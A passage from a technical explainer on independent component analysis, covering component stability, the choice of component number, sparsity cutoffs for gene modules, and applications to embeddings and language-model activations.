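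The 1,000 fits don't test whether a component depends on the particular data, because they all use the same table. Sastry and colleagues have some evidence on this from adding 30 new gene expression profiles to an existing collection of 278. Of the 92 modules from the old collection, 88 reappeared almost unchanged among the 98 from the enlarged collection.

### When DBSCAN joins components that differ

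DBSCAN requires each component to be close to some members of its cluster, not all, so a chain of neighbours can join dissimilar components. Suppose 100 runs each return one version of a component, with 25 versions at 0 degrees, 25 at 25 degrees, 25 at 50 degrees and 25 at 75 degrees. Neighbouring groups correlate at 0.906, which is just within the radius. The components at either end have exactly 50 neighbours, counting themselves, so all 100 are core points and form one cluster. But the two ends correlate at only 0.26, and the centroid lies at 37.5 degrees, where no run found a component.

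Average linkage merges groups less readily here. It would merge the groups into two pairs, but the mean similarity between those pairs is only 0.61, so they would probably stay separate unless the user asked for very few clusters.

Chaining can also produce a robust component where the data don't determine one. Suppose two of the sources are Gaussian, so ICA can find the plane they span but not the axes within it. If each run places the two axes at a random angle, the 100 runs scatter 200 components evenly around the plane. Ignoring sign, directions in the plane span 180 degrees, and a radius of 26 degrees on either side covers 52 of them, so a typical component has about 57 neighbours. Nearly all of the components are core points, and DBSCAN joins them into one cluster. The centroid points roughly along whichever component was used as the reference for the signs.

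The problem disappears with three Gaussian sources. The axes scatter over a three-dimensional space, and a typical component has only about 30 neighbours, so DBSCAN discards all of these components. The risk is therefore greatest when pairs of components rotate into each other.

A cluster's size and lowest internal correlation can show that something is wrong with it. The cluster from the Gaussian plane has 200 members from 100 runs, but it would have 100 if each run contributed one copy. The chain of four groups has the right number of members, but its lowest internal correlation is only 0.26. Researchers could publish both figures with each robust component, since neither requires further fitting.

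### One example with both methods

The two methods can disagree even when no chaining occurs. Suppose that 100 runs return 20 components each, and consider three of the components:

- A appears in 97 runs.
- B appears in 30 runs.
- C appears whole in 60 runs. In the other 40, it splits into two perpendicular halves, each of which correlates with the whole at 0.71.

Suppose also that copies of the same component correlate at 0.98 and unrelated components at 0.03. The table shows each method's results for these components if Icasso places each group in its own cluster.

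| Group | Members | Icasso quality index | DBSCAN result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 0.95 | kept |
| B | 30 | 0.95 | discarded |
| C, whole | 60 | 0.92 | kept |
| C, first half | 40 | 0.93 | discarded |
| C, second half | 40 | 0.93 | discarded |

The quality index hardly distinguishes the groups because it measures how tight a cluster is, not how many runs contributed to it, so B scores as well as A although 70 runs missed it. Whether a cluster meets DBSCAN's minimum does depend on how many runs contributed, but a cluster that passes may be tight or loose. Knowing both a cluster's size and its internal similarity is better than knowing either alone.

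Small changes in the numbers would change how DBSCAN treats C. If 45 runs returned C whole and 55 returned it in halves, DBSCAN would keep the halves and discard the whole. If the runs divided 50 to 50, it would keep all three, and the final set would describe the same structure twice. If C split unevenly, so that the whole correlated at 0.95 with the larger part, those two would form one cluster of 100 members and the smaller part would be discarded.

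Icasso has a different weakness, because average linkage may merge the whole of C with one of its halves if the user asks for too few clusters. That mixed cluster of 100 members would still have an index of about 0.81, above the level where Li and colleagues saw their drop. A splitting component is often a sign that the number of components per run is wrong.

### Why the number of components matters

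Changing the number of components in ICA can alter every component, as the review *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets* points out. In PCA, by contrast, going from 40 components to 50 leaves the first 40 unchanged. Researchers usually set the number of ICA components by using PCA to reduce the data to *M* dimensions, whitening the result and fitting *M* components.

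If *M* is too small, PCA discards low-variance directions, which may include rare features, before ICA runs. There may also be more sources than remaining dimensions, in which case some components must mix several sources.

If *M* is too large, ICA can produce extreme patterns from noise. For any one of *n* observations of pure Gaussian noise in *M* dimensions, there is a direction along which that observation scores about √*M* while the other scores stay close to Gaussian. The excess kurtosis along that direction is roughly *M*²/*n*. With 500 components and 4,000 genes, this is about 62, far above the 3 of a Laplace source, so a search for high kurtosis would select the noise. With 100 components, it is only 2.5.

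### The 99% rule and OptICA

Many of the bacterial studies set *M* to the number of principal components that together explain 99% of the variance. This rule is quick to apply, but it depends only on variance. It would keep 507 components if 512 directions all had equal variance, but only one if a single direction held 99% of the variance, which an extreme outlier could cause.

McConn and colleagues tested the rule on four bacterial datasets, repeating the full clustering procedure over a wide range of *M*. They tried every value from 2 to 276 for the *E. coli* collection of 278 samples, and every fifth value from 5 to 815 for an *E. coli* collection of 815 samples. They then built a tree by linking components at neighbouring values of *M* that correlated above 0.3.

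At low values of *M*, a single component often contained the genes of several regulators. For example, one component combined the genes controlled by two proteins, XylR and CsqR, and split into one component for each at higher values. Components usually persisted once they had appeared. At high values, the new components often had one dominant gene, whose weight was more than twice the next largest. In the larger *E. coli* collection, nearly all the new components beyond 500 were of this kind.

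The 99% rule chose too few components for *B. subtilis*, where it found only about half the possible number of modules matching known regulators. It chose too many for the larger *E. coli* collection, where 51 of the 179 modules had a single dominant gene.

McConn and colleagues proposed a different rule, called OptICA. It compares two counts at each value of *M*:

- Conserved components, which closely match a component found at the largest value of *M*.
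- Non-single-gene components, which are all the robust components without one dominant gene.

When *M* is small, many components are still mixtures that will later split, so there are fewer conserved components than non-single-gene ones. When *M* is near its maximum, almost every component is conserved but many have a single dominant gene, so there are more conserved components than non-single-gene ones. OptICA selects the value of *M* where the two counts are equal. In an invented example, *M* = 100 gives 80 robust components, of which 60 are conserved and 2 are single-gene, so the counts are 60 and 78. *M* = 200 gives 110 robust components, of which 90 are conserved and 20 are single-gene. Both counts are then 90, so OptICA selects *M* = 200.

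OptICA and the 99% rule gave similar results for the smaller *E. coli* collection. For the larger one, OptICA greatly reduced the number of single-gene components and lost few that matched regulators. In *B. subtilis*, it found many more matches, partly because it separated the genes of two regulators, NadR and BirA, that the published analysis had merged. In *S. aureus*, the two methods found the same number of matches.

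McConn and colleagues also measured how closely each module matched its regulator's known targets, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the module's genes that are known targets with the share of known targets that the module contains. The average score did not differ significantly between the two rules. Comparisons that count single-gene components favor OptICA by design, since its rule uses them directly. The matches with known regulators are more convincing because OptICA does not use them.

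As published, the rule requires a lot of computation. McConn and colleagues argue that one can increase *M* step by step and stop early, but they define conserved components by comparison with the largest *M*, so the decomposition at that value has to be fitted first. The underlying idea is still used, though. In *Laboratory Evolution Reveals Transcriptional Mechanisms Underlying Thermal Adaptation of Escherichia coli* (2025), Rychel, Chen and colleagues worked with modules from more than 1,000 *E. coli* samples. They describe choosing *M* as high as possible without creating many single-gene components, which gave 201 modules. They note that at lower values the components become too dense to represent biological signals.

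### The stability-profile method

Instead of examining the gene weights, one can look for the value of *M* at which the components stop being reproducible. Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, tried this on 37 cancer datasets with 13,027 samples in total. Their method is as follows:

1. For each value of *M* from 2 to 100, run FastICA 100 times. (They used steps of five above 50.)
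2. Sort the pooled components into *M* clusters with Icasso, and compute the quality index of each.
3. Sort the indices from highest to lowest. This list is the stability profile for that *M*.
4. Plot all the profiles together and fit two straight lines to the points, assigning each point to the closer line. Take the rank where the lines cross as the number of components.

Two lines fit the profiles because the profiles change shape as *M* increases. At low *M*, the indices decline fairly evenly from the most stable component to the least, and the steeper line follows this decline. At high *M*, a long tail of components appears with indices between 0.2 and 0.4, and the flatter line follows this tail. Kairov and colleagues call the point where the lines cross the Maximally Stable Transcriptome Dimension (MSTD).

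For METABRIC, the study's largest breast cancer dataset, the MSTD was 29. Across relatively large datasets, it ranged from about 15 to 30 and depended only weakly on the number of samples. The chosen components explained 45% to 75% of the variance, with a median of 56%, so the 99% rule would keep many more components in these datasets.

Increasing *M* lowered the average stability of all the components, but it had little effect on the ten most stable. At *M* = 100, 90% of the components found at the MSTD still had a counterpart, meaning that each was the other's best match. About 15% had also split. Setting *M* too high is therefore less harmful than setting it too low, at least if one ranks the components by stability afterwards.

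Kairov and colleagues compared components across six breast cancer datasets and found that the more stable ones were more likely to recur in other datasets. Ranking components by stability predicted recurrence much better than ranking them by kurtosis or explained variance.

However, stopping at the MSTD can miss known signals or merge them. Kairov and colleagues looked in METABRIC for patterns that earlier cancer studies had found. A pattern linked to inflammation appeared reliably only with more than 38 components, well above the MSTD of 29. A general immune pattern appeared with as few as 4, but it separated into components for T cells, B cells and myeloid cells only with about 30 or more.

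McConn and colleagues found similar limits in bacteria. The MSTD was too low for the smaller *E. coli* collection and *S. aureus*, because the number of modules matching known regulators was still rising at that number of components. On the other two datasets, the method didn't settle on a value. *Icasso algorithm*, the stabilized-ica documentation for a Python version of Icasso, also warns that profiles from other data may not have the same shape, and recommends using the plot as an aid to judgement.

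Computing time is another constraint. Kairov and colleagues estimate that running more than 2,000 decompositions on a dataset with 1,000 samples takes about seven hours on an ordinary laptop. They stopped at 100 components partly because FastICA converges much less reliably above that. A million tokens of activations from a language model layer with 512 or more dimensions is a far larger dataset, so scanning a few widely spaced values of *M* is more realistic than trying all of them.

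### Are components with one large weight mistakes?

OptICA treats components with a single dominant gene as a sign that *M* is too high, but Kairov and colleagues found that some of them are real. In METABRIC with 100 components, they collected the 98 genes that dominated at least one component, alone or in a small group. The list was strongly enriched in genes that are more active in breast cancers with the oestrogen receptor, and several of these components recurred in independent datasets. The disagreement is partly due to OptICA's purpose, which is to find genes that a regulator controls together. A component with one gene can't reveal such a group, even if that gene varies for a good biological reason.

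For neural networks, the answer depends on whether the observations are neurons or tokens. When neurons are the observations, a component with one dominant weight singles out one neuron. Some neurons represent one thing, so this could be a feature that researchers want, but OptICA would count it against the chosen *M*. Such a component is less likely to be noise than in the gene data, because with the 11,008 neurons and 128 components in Liu and colleagues' study, the formula *M*²/*n* gives an excess kurtosis of only about 1.5.

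When tokens are the observations, the equivalent is a component that is active on one token, like the corrupted row in the earlier example. With 512 components and a million tokens, noise alone would give an excess kurtosis of only about 0.26, so choosing too many components is unlikely to produce a component with one huge score. The token probably has an unusual activation. Lowering *M* may not remove the component, because an outlier that large can add enough variance for PCA to keep its direction.

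## How does a sparsity cutoff turn a component into a module?

Most weights in a component are close to zero, but few are exactly zero, so researchers need a cutoff to turn the component into a list of members.

*Two novel genes identified by large-scale transcriptomic analysis are essential for biofilm* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2023) gives the weight of every gene in a module found by applying ICA to gene expression data from the bacterium *Vibrio vulnificus*. Each component has 4,264 weights, and the cutoff reduced this one to 14 genes, with weights from 0.096 to 0.231. The FastICA software used in the study normally scales a component so that its squared weights add up to 1, which makes a typical weight about 0.015. On that scale, the weights of the 14 genes are 6 to 15 times as large as a typical weight.

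The 14 genes account for only about 39% of the total squared weight. The other 4,250 genes have tiny weights that together make up the remaining 61%, so a module summarizes a component but leaves much of it out.

### Removing the largest weights one by one

For their *E. coli* study, Sastry and colleagues modified a method from Frigyesi, Veerla and colleagues (2006), in *Independent component analysis reveals new and biologically significant structures in micro array data*. Their version works on one component at a time:

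1. Compute D'Agostino's K², a measure of how far the weights are from a bell curve.
2. If K² is below the cutoff, stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the gene with the largest absolute weight and go back to step 1.
4. The removed genes form the module.

K² combines the skewness and excess kurtosis of the weights. Skewness, *g*₁, measures lopsidedness. It is the average of ((*w* − mean)/standard deviation)³, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. Excess kurtosis, *g*₂, uses the fourth power instead of the third and subtracts 3. The test converts these into two scores, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, which each roughly follow a standard bell curve if the weights are Gaussian. K² is the sum of their squares, *Z*₁² + *Z*₂². For Gaussian weights, K² averages about 2 and exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time.

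In an invented example, a component has 4,000 neurons. Ten have weights of about 12, ten of about 8 and twenty of about 5. The other 3,960 weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. K² starts at about 2,700. It falls to about 1,200 after the procedure removes the ten largest weights, to about 300 after twenty, and to almost nothing after all forty. With a cutoff of 550, the procedure stops after 18 removals, so the module has ten neurons from the top group and eight from the next.

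Biologists use the cutoff as a tuning parameter rather than a significance test. They set it far above 5.99, so the weights left behind are not close to Gaussian. Sastry and colleagues used a cutoff of 550 for about 3,900 genes. By the formula for K², a symmetric set of that many weights can fall below this cutoff with an excess kurtosis of almost 7, more than twice that of a Laplace distribution.

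### Calibration on bacteria

To choose the cutoff of 550, Sastry and colleagues compared modules with regulons, the sets of genes that known regulators control. They first took the 20 genes with the largest absolute weights in each component and looked for a regulon that overlapped with them far more than chance would explain. If several did, they chose the one with the strongest statistical evidence. They then tried every K² cutoff from 200 to 1,000 in steps of 50 and calculated an F1 score for how well each resulting module matched its regulon. The average F1 was highest at 550.

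F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* (precision) is the share of the module's genes that are in the regulon and *R* (recall) is the share of the regulon's genes that are in the module. One of their modules, PurR-1, has 16 genes, and the regulator PurR has a regulon of 36. If we count only the 13 purine synthesis genes they list as confirmed targets, *P* is 13/16, *R* is 13/36 and F1 is 0.5. Recall is low partly because ICA put other PurR targets in a second module, PurR-2, and no cutoff on PurR-1 alone can fix that split.

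Other groups repeated the calibration on their own data. Rajput, Tsunemoto and colleagues (2022) studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections, in *Machine learning from Pseudomonas aeruginosa transcriptomes identifies independently modulated sets of genes*. Im, Lee and Choi (2022) studied a type of *E. coli* that causes severe food poisoning in *Independent Component Analysis Identifies the Modulons Expanding the Transcriptional Regulatory Networks*.

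| Study | Bacterium | K² cutoffs tried | Cutoff chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | *E. coli*, mostly laboratory strains | 200–1,000 | 550 |
| Rajput and colleagues | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 50–2,000 | 420 |
| Im and colleagues | *E. coli*, disease-causing | 1,500–2,500 | 1,800 |
| Lee and colleagues | *Vibrio vulnificus* | 200–1,000 | 600 |

The chosen values differ by a factor of more than four, but they aren't fully comparable. Im and colleagues tested no values below 1,500, so they can't rule out that a value near 550 would have scored better. Rajput and colleagues describe steps of 50, which would not include 420. Lee and colleagues took their known regulons from RegulonDB, a database for a different species, *E. coli*. Some researchers skip the calibration. *High-resolution temporal profiling of E. coli transcriptional response* uses a fixed cutoff of 800.

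Calibrating the cutoff on known sets can also count discoveries as mistakes. The 14-gene module from *V. vulnificus* consists mostly of known targets of the regulator BrpT, but it includes two genes that nobody had linked to BrpT. F1 would have counted both as errors, but Lee and colleagues showed in the laboratory that BrpT binds next to both genes and activates them. One of them, *brpN*, has the third-smallest weight in the module, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have excluded it.

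Choosing the cutoff and reporting the score on the same components also inflates the score. Sastry and colleagues avoided this when they compared datasets. They split the components at random into three groups, chose the cutoff on the training components and scored it on the rest.

### Why a cutoff does not transfer

The effect of sample size on K² follows from its definition, and the derivation is short. In *n* independent Gaussian values, skewness has a standard error of about √(6/*n*) and excess kurtosis of about √(24/*n*). For small departures from a bell curve, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are roughly the skewness and excess kurtosis divided by these errors, so

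K² ≈ *n*(*g*₁²/6 + *g*₂²/24)

If the distribution's shape stays the same, K² therefore grows in proportion to *n*. For larger departures from normality, K² rises more slowly with kurtosis than this formula predicts, but it is still proportional to *n* in large samples. The table applies the full definition of K² to symmetric distributions.

| Excess kurtosis | 4,000 genes | 11,008 neurons | 1,000,000 tokens |
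|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 380 |
| 1 | 79 | 210 | 19,000 |
| 3 (Laplace) | 290 | 780 | 70,000 |

A cutoff of 550 would remove no scores from a Laplace-shaped component with 4,000 genes, so the module would be empty. With a million tokens, the procedure would remove scores until the excess kurtosis fell to about 0.12. The invented component shows the same effect. If it had a million entries in the same proportions, 10,000 would be large, and the same cutoff would select about 9,800 of them (98%), compared with 18 of 40 (45%) in the original.

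Dividing the cutoff by *n* removes this effect. The cutoffs for laboratory *E. coli* and *V. vulnificus* are then almost equal, at 0.140 and 0.141 per gene, and the same rate would give a cutoff of about 140,000 for a million tokens. But the number of genes doesn't explain all the differences between bacteria. At this rate, a cutoff of 1,800 would correspond to nearly 13,000 genes, more than twice as many as *E. coli* strains have. The best cutoff also depends on how noisy the small weights are and on which known sets are available.

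In *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets*, Sastry, Hu and colleagues (2021) recalibrated the cutoff for each of five *E. coli* datasets, even though all five had the same 3,880 genes. Researchers who apply ICA to neural networks have even more reason to recalibrate it.

### Other ways to draw the line

The simplest alternative is a fixed z-score cutoff, which keeps every weight more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. *Independent component analysis of Alzheimer's DNA microarray gene expression data* kept genes with loadings above 2 and set the rest to zero. In the invented component, a cutoff of two standard deviations keeps all 40 large weights but also about 43 from the bell curve. A cutoff of three keeps the 40 and perhaps one other.

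A z-score cutoff returns a list even when there is nothing to find. If all 4,000 weights followed a bell curve, about 11 would still be more than three standard deviations from the mean, and with a million tokens, about 2,700 would be. The K² procedure would return an empty list in both cases at any of the cutoffs used for bacteria.

Extreme weights also distort z-scores because they increase the standard deviation. Adding one neuron with a weight of 100 to the invented component raises the three-standard-deviation cutoff from about 4 to about 6, which excludes the twenty neurons with weights of 5. The K² procedure removes the outlier first, so it can't cause the others to be excluded.

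Top-*k* lists keep the *k* largest weights. They don't depend on sample size and are convenient for a first look at a component, as in the calibration above. But they give every module the same size. PurR-2 has 10 genes, while a module of virulence genes in Im and colleagues' study has 44. A top-20 list would add 10 genes to PurR-2 and cut 24 from the virulence module.

McConn and colleagues clustered the weights because this requires neither a cutoff nor known gene sets. They used k-means to divide the absolute weights into groups, so that each weight is close to its group's average, and kept the top two groups. Rajput and colleagues recommend doing this with three groups when no regulons are available. *Machine Learning Uncovers a Data-Driven Transcriptional Regulatory Network for the Crenarchaeal Thermoacidophile* also used three groups for a heat-loving microbe whose gene regulation is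 poorly documented.

The number of groups strongly affects which neurons k-means selects. K-means minimises the total squared distance to the group averages, and thousands of small differences can add up to more than a few large ones. With two groups, it separates the invented component's 40 large weights from the rest. With three, the best solution splits the bell curve of small weights at about 1, so the top two groups contain roughly 1,300 neurons. If the small weights were half as spread out, the top two of three groups would contain exactly the 40 neurons with large weights.

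K-means with two groups can also fail. If only ten weights were large, all at 8, k-means would get a lower total squared distance by splitting the bell curve and grouping those ten with its upper part. The risk is greatest for rare features, which ICA is supposed to be good at finding. The boundary is worth checking on a histogram before accepting the result.

### Positive and negative members

Because the K² procedure ranks absolute weights, a module can contain genes with opposite signs. In PurR-1, the 14 positive genes are associated with making purines, building blocks of DNA. One of the two negative genes encodes the first enzyme for breaking purines down, and the other, *ydhC*, a probable transporter. When the positive genes become more active, the negative ones become less active, which a single label such as "purine synthesis" would hide. Sastry and colleagues used this contrast to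 suggest that *ydhC* pumps purines out of the cell.

Two lists are even more useful for scores across tokens, because the two ends of a component can represent different features. Each list then needs its own label and test. Separate cutoffs for the two tails may also help if one is much longer than the other.

Keeping only the positive side, as in the *E. coli* study with the fixed cutoff of 800, would remove genes like *ydhC*. It also makes the result depend on the component's arbitrary sign. Sastry and colleagues flip each component so that the positive list is the longer one. If the positive list has six genes and the negative list has five, a small change in the cutoff could make the negative list longer and flip the component's sign. Anyone comparing lists between runs should therefore first match the signs using the full weights.

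### How stable is the membership?

The Jaccard index measures how similar two lists are. It is the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The table applies it to the invented component. The third column compares each module with the one at a cutoff of 550. The last column compares two runs at the same cutoff, assuming that small errors shuffle the neurons within each group in each run but never move a neuron between groups.

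| K² cutoff | Module size | Jaccard index with the module at 550 | Expected Jaccard index between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 550 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 26 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 5.99 | 39 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

For example, at 550 each run selects all ten neurons from the top group and eight of the ten from the next. On average, the runs share 6.4 of those eight, so their lists have 16.4 neurons in common out of 19.6 distinct neurons, a ratio of 0.84.

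Modules can differ this much even if the components are almost identical. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 could reorder nearly equal weights, but the two runs' full weights would still correlate at more than 0.99, so clustering the runs would treat them as copies of the same component. The modules differ because the cutoff falls within a group of similar weights. A cutoff of 6.5, in the gap between two groups, would select the same 20 neurons every time.

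Averaging the runs before applying the cutoff hides this problem. Researchers could instead apply the cutoff to each run separately and report how often each neuron is in the module. At 550, the top group would appear in 100% of runs, the next group in 80% and the third in none.

Published overlap figures are often higher than the Jaccard index would be. Sastry, Hu and colleagues compared modules using the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared members by the size of the smaller list. One of their modules had four genes in one collection of data and six in another. If all four were among the six, the overlap coefficient would be 1 but the Jaccard index only 0.67. The overlap coefficient can also be lower than the correlation between two components' weights, although they describe that correlation as a lower bound. At a cutoff of 1,800, the invented runs have an expected overlap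 coefficient of 0.8 despite their correlation of more than 0.99.

Changing the data can alter a module more than changing the seed does. All five of the *E. coli* datasets produced a module for the regulator CysB, and on average each module shared 87% of its genes with the others. But the module from the smallest dataset also contained many genes that the others lacked, apparently because ICA had merged several signals. *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain* reports that using data from other strains also changed which genes the modules contained.

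A minimum module size can turn a small change in membership into the loss of a whole module. Im and colleagues discarded modules with fewer than five genes, which reduced 85 components to 64 modules. Under that rule, a module with five genes in one analysis would be discarded in another that assigned it only four.

### Choosing a cutoff without known gene sets

In a neural network, researchers can't calibrate the cutoff against regulons. They have at least three alternatives, but none is an established standard for ICA.

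Labelled concepts are the closest substitute when the module is a list of tokens. People could mark which tokens in a text are Korean or part of a citation, and F1 could compare the marked tokens with each component's list. The cutoff should be chosen using one set of concepts and the final score calculated using another. Labels don't identify which neurons represent a concept, so a list of neurons has to be tested by whether their combined activity predicts the label on new text. Like regulons, labels are also incomplete, because a component may represent something that nobody thought to mark.

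Held-out prediction doesn't need labels. It measures how well a component reproduces its full scores on new text when all the weights outside the module are set to zero. In the invented component, if the neurons' activations were uncorrelated and equally variable, the 40 largest weights would give a correlation of 0.63 with the full score, and the 18 selected at a cutoff of 550 would give 0.55. Real activations are correlated, so the figures have to be measured. In a similar calculation from the gene studies, Rychel and colleagues rebuilt three bacterial datasets using only the genes in the modules, and this explained 68% to 76% of the variance. This wasn't a held-out test, because they used the same data that had produced the modules.

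A sensitivity curve, which requires only the weights, shows how the module changes as the cutoff moves. Where the curve is flat, the exact cutoff doesn't matter. For the invented component, any weight cutoff between 8 and 12 gives ten neurons, any between 5 and 8 gives twenty, and any between about 4 and 5 gives forty. The curve is a good reason to avoid a cutoff right at 8, but choosing between ten, twenty and forty neurons requires labels or predictions.

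## What happens when these methods are applied to embeddings and language models?

Researchers have tried parts of the procedure on word embeddings, language model activations, and text embeddings, which represent a whole sentence or document as one list of numbers. One study of word embeddings and one of text embeddings tested whether components recur between runs. The most detailed study of activations got ICA to converge but did not test whether a second run would give the same components.

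### Ten runs on word embeddings

Li and colleagues used more of the procedure than the other two studies. Their embeddings came from FastText, a program that learns one vector per word, so "bank" has the same 300-number vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. They used 50,000 words each from English, Japanese and Chinese. A multilingual dictionary supplied 6,903 words that the languages share, and the rest were the most frequent words in each language. The words are the observations, so each word has a score on every component.

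After ten runs per language, 118 of the 300 English clusters (39%), 104 of the Chinese (35%) and 64 of the Japanese (21%) had an Icasso quality index above 0.8, although some of these may be components that appeared only once. All ten runs used the same words, so they tested the effect of the random start but not of the vocabulary. Drawing a new sample of words for each run would have tested both.

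It isn't clear why Japanese had so few. Li and colleagues suggest that the dictionary favours English, its source language, and that its coverage of Chinese brings in more meanings. But the dictionary supplied only 14% of the words in each language. The quality of the three sets of embeddings could matter just as much, and nobody has repeated the analysis with different words.

To interpret a component, they listed its three highest-scoring words, which is a top-*k* list with *k* = 3 from the positive end only. The words for one English component were "boat", "sail" and "buoy", for another "nun", "pope" and "monk", and for a third "sum", "cosine" and "ray". Since ICA doesn't fix a component's sign, the three lowest-scoring words are an equally valid description of it, unless they set the signs by a rule the paper doesn't state.

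When Li and colleagues matched components across languages, they used the best 118 from each language, whether or not they met the 0.8 threshold. The Japanese set therefore included 54 clusters below the threshold, and the Chinese set included 14.

They also tried BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. They used translated transcripts of TED talks so the three languages would share the same contexts. ICA did not converge, and they left the results out. They attributed this mainly to too little data, although the later experiments on GPT-2 suggest another possible cause.

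### Eight runs on text embeddings

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, used ICA to compare 25 text embedding models. They wanted to know whether a model that is good at matching sentences with their translations keeps the difference between the two languages in a single direction. For each model and language, they did the following:

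1. Embed 5,000 English sentences and their translations, which gives 10,000 vectors.
2. Fit ICA to all of them together, with 32 components.
3. Subtract the scores of each translation from those of its English sentence.
4. Average the absolute differences for each component.

A component with a much larger average than the others is called the peak. The Gini coefficient measures how prominent the peak is, and it ranges from 0 if all 32 averages are equal to nearly 1 if a single component accounts for their entire sum.

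Because FastICA starts at random, Myntti and colleagues checked whether the peak survives a new start. They ran ICA eight times on each combination of four models and ten languages, for a total of 320 fits. The Gini coefficient hardly changed between runs. Its standard deviation was at most 1% of its mean in every case except Finnish in one model, where it was slightly higher. But runs that found different directions could still have similar coefficients, since the coefficient depends only on how unequal the averages are. They therefore also correlated the weights of each run's peak component with those of the peaks from the other seven runs.

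| Embedding model | Languages with a consistent peak component |
|---|---|
| LaBSE | 10 of 10 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 9 of 10 |
| bge-m3 | 7 of 10 |

"Consistent" here means comparable to a plotted example, LaBSE with German, not above a fixed threshold. Most of the exceptions were partial. For Ukrainian in bge-m3, six of the eight runs agreed on one peak, and the other two agreed only with each other.

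A split of six and two could arise because the two runs stopped at a different solution from the other six. It could also arise if all eight runs found the same 32 components and two of those components each carry part of the difference between the languages. Small errors would then decide which of the two had the larger average, so the problem would be the rule for picking the peak, not the fit. Clustering all 256 components from the eight runs would distinguish these explanations, because both components would appear in every run if the second is correct.

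The result is encouraging, but the test was easy in several respects. Myntti and colleagues chose models and data with a sustained peak because they needed one to test its stability. The component they followed is also an unusually good target for ICA. Half of the sentences are English and half are not, so a direction that separated the languages perfectly would have only two scores, +1 and −1. The average log cosh of those scores would be 0.43, compared with 0.37 for a Gaussian and 0.34 for a Laplace distribution. By that measure, the language direction is further from Gaussian than a Laplace source is, and ICA should find it from almost any starting point. A feature that appears in one sentence in a thousand, or one whose scores are nearly Gaussian, may behave quite differently.

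The small number of components also helps. In early trials, Myntti and colleagues found that fits with many components gave no peak or did not converge, which they attribute to small and uniform datasets. Average stability also fell as the number of components rose in Kairov and colleagues' cancer data. Agreement on the clearest of 32 components is therefore weak evidence about the other 31, and weaker evidence about a fit with several hundred.

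The stability test also does not cover the smallest datasets in the study. One has only 80 pairs of documents and summaries, or 160 vectors. With 32 components and 160 vectors, ICA can find a direction in pure Gaussian noise that singles out one document and has an excess kurtosis above 5. With the 10,000 vectors in the stability test, the excess kurtosis of a direction found in such noise is about 0.1.

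Comparing components by their weights can also make nearly identical components look unrelated, or different components look alike. Correlating their scores avoids both errors. As an example of the first error, suppose that two of the directions left after PCA have variances of 100 and 1. In whitened data, one run returns the direction (0.995, 0.1) and another returns (0.995, −0.1), so their scores correlate at 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviations, 10 and 1, gives weights on the original data of about (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), which are at right angles.

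### Why plain FastICA fails on activations

A language model's activations are harder to fit. Liu and Han fitted ICA separately to the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each model, they drew a million token positions from a public collection of documents. They cut each document off after 1,024 tokens and ran the model on the whole shortened document, so that every activation reflected the words before it. They also fitted ICA to the models' input embeddings, which have one row per vocabulary item.

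They attribute the failures to three properties of activations. Activations have many dimensions (768 even in GPT-2 Small), a few tokens have enormous activations, and a fit can include a few components that converge very slowly or oscillate without converging. Standard FastICA accepts a fit only when every component has converged, so these few components can make the fit fail for a whole layer.

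ICA may have a worse reputation than it deserves. Liu and Han point out that an influential early paper on sparse autoencoders used an ordinary FastICA program as its baseline. If that program returned few usable components, the paper was partly comparing a tuned sparse autoencoder with an ICA fit that had failed.

Their workflow makes three changes to FastICA. The first concerns the data, the second the stopping rule, and the third the number of components.

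### Giving every activation the same length

Before centring and whitening, Liu and Han divide each activation by its length, √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …), so that every row has length 1. They call this row normalisation.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million tokens have activations 50 times as long as the others. Each contributes 2,500 times as much squared length as an ordinary token, so together they account for about 71% of the total, and whitening would mostly reflect them. Shrinking the direction they share would not solve this, because the long activations also differ slightly from each other. If one differs from the rest by 2% of its length, that difference is as large as an entire ordinary activation, and it lies in a direction that ordinary tokens use. Row normalisation would reduce these tokens' share of the total squared length to 0.1%.

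Scaling activations to unit length discards their original lengths, so (2, 1, 5) and (4, 2, 10) become identical. It also makes a feature's score depend on what else is in the activation. Suppose a feature has strength 3 and the rest of the activation is at right angles to it. If the rest has length 4, the total length is 5 and the feature's score is 0.6. If the rest has length 40, the score falls to 0.07, although the feature is just as strong. Liu and Han argue that the components remain useful in their later tests despite this loss.

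Row normalisation also removes one advantage of treating tokens as observations, which is that any invertible change of the columns leaves the scores unchanged. After normalisation, this is true only of changes that preserve length, such as rotations. Stretching the residual stream would give different normalised rows, and possibly different components.

### Accepting a fit when 95% of components have settled

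FastICA programs usually measure how far a component has moved in one round by taking one minus the absolute dot product of its old and new directions. Liu and Han use a threshold of 0.0001, which corresponds to a turn of about 0.8 degrees.

The strict rule requires all components to be below the threshold. If a layer does not meet this rule within the allowed number of rounds, a softer rule uses the 95th percentile, so the layer passes if about 95% of its components are below the threshold. With 768 components, roughly 38 can still be changing.

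They keep components that have not converged but flag them, since a component that converges slowly may still have a recognisable pattern. They avoid relying on flagged components where convergence matters, and used only converged components in their later labelling study.

### Asking for fewer components

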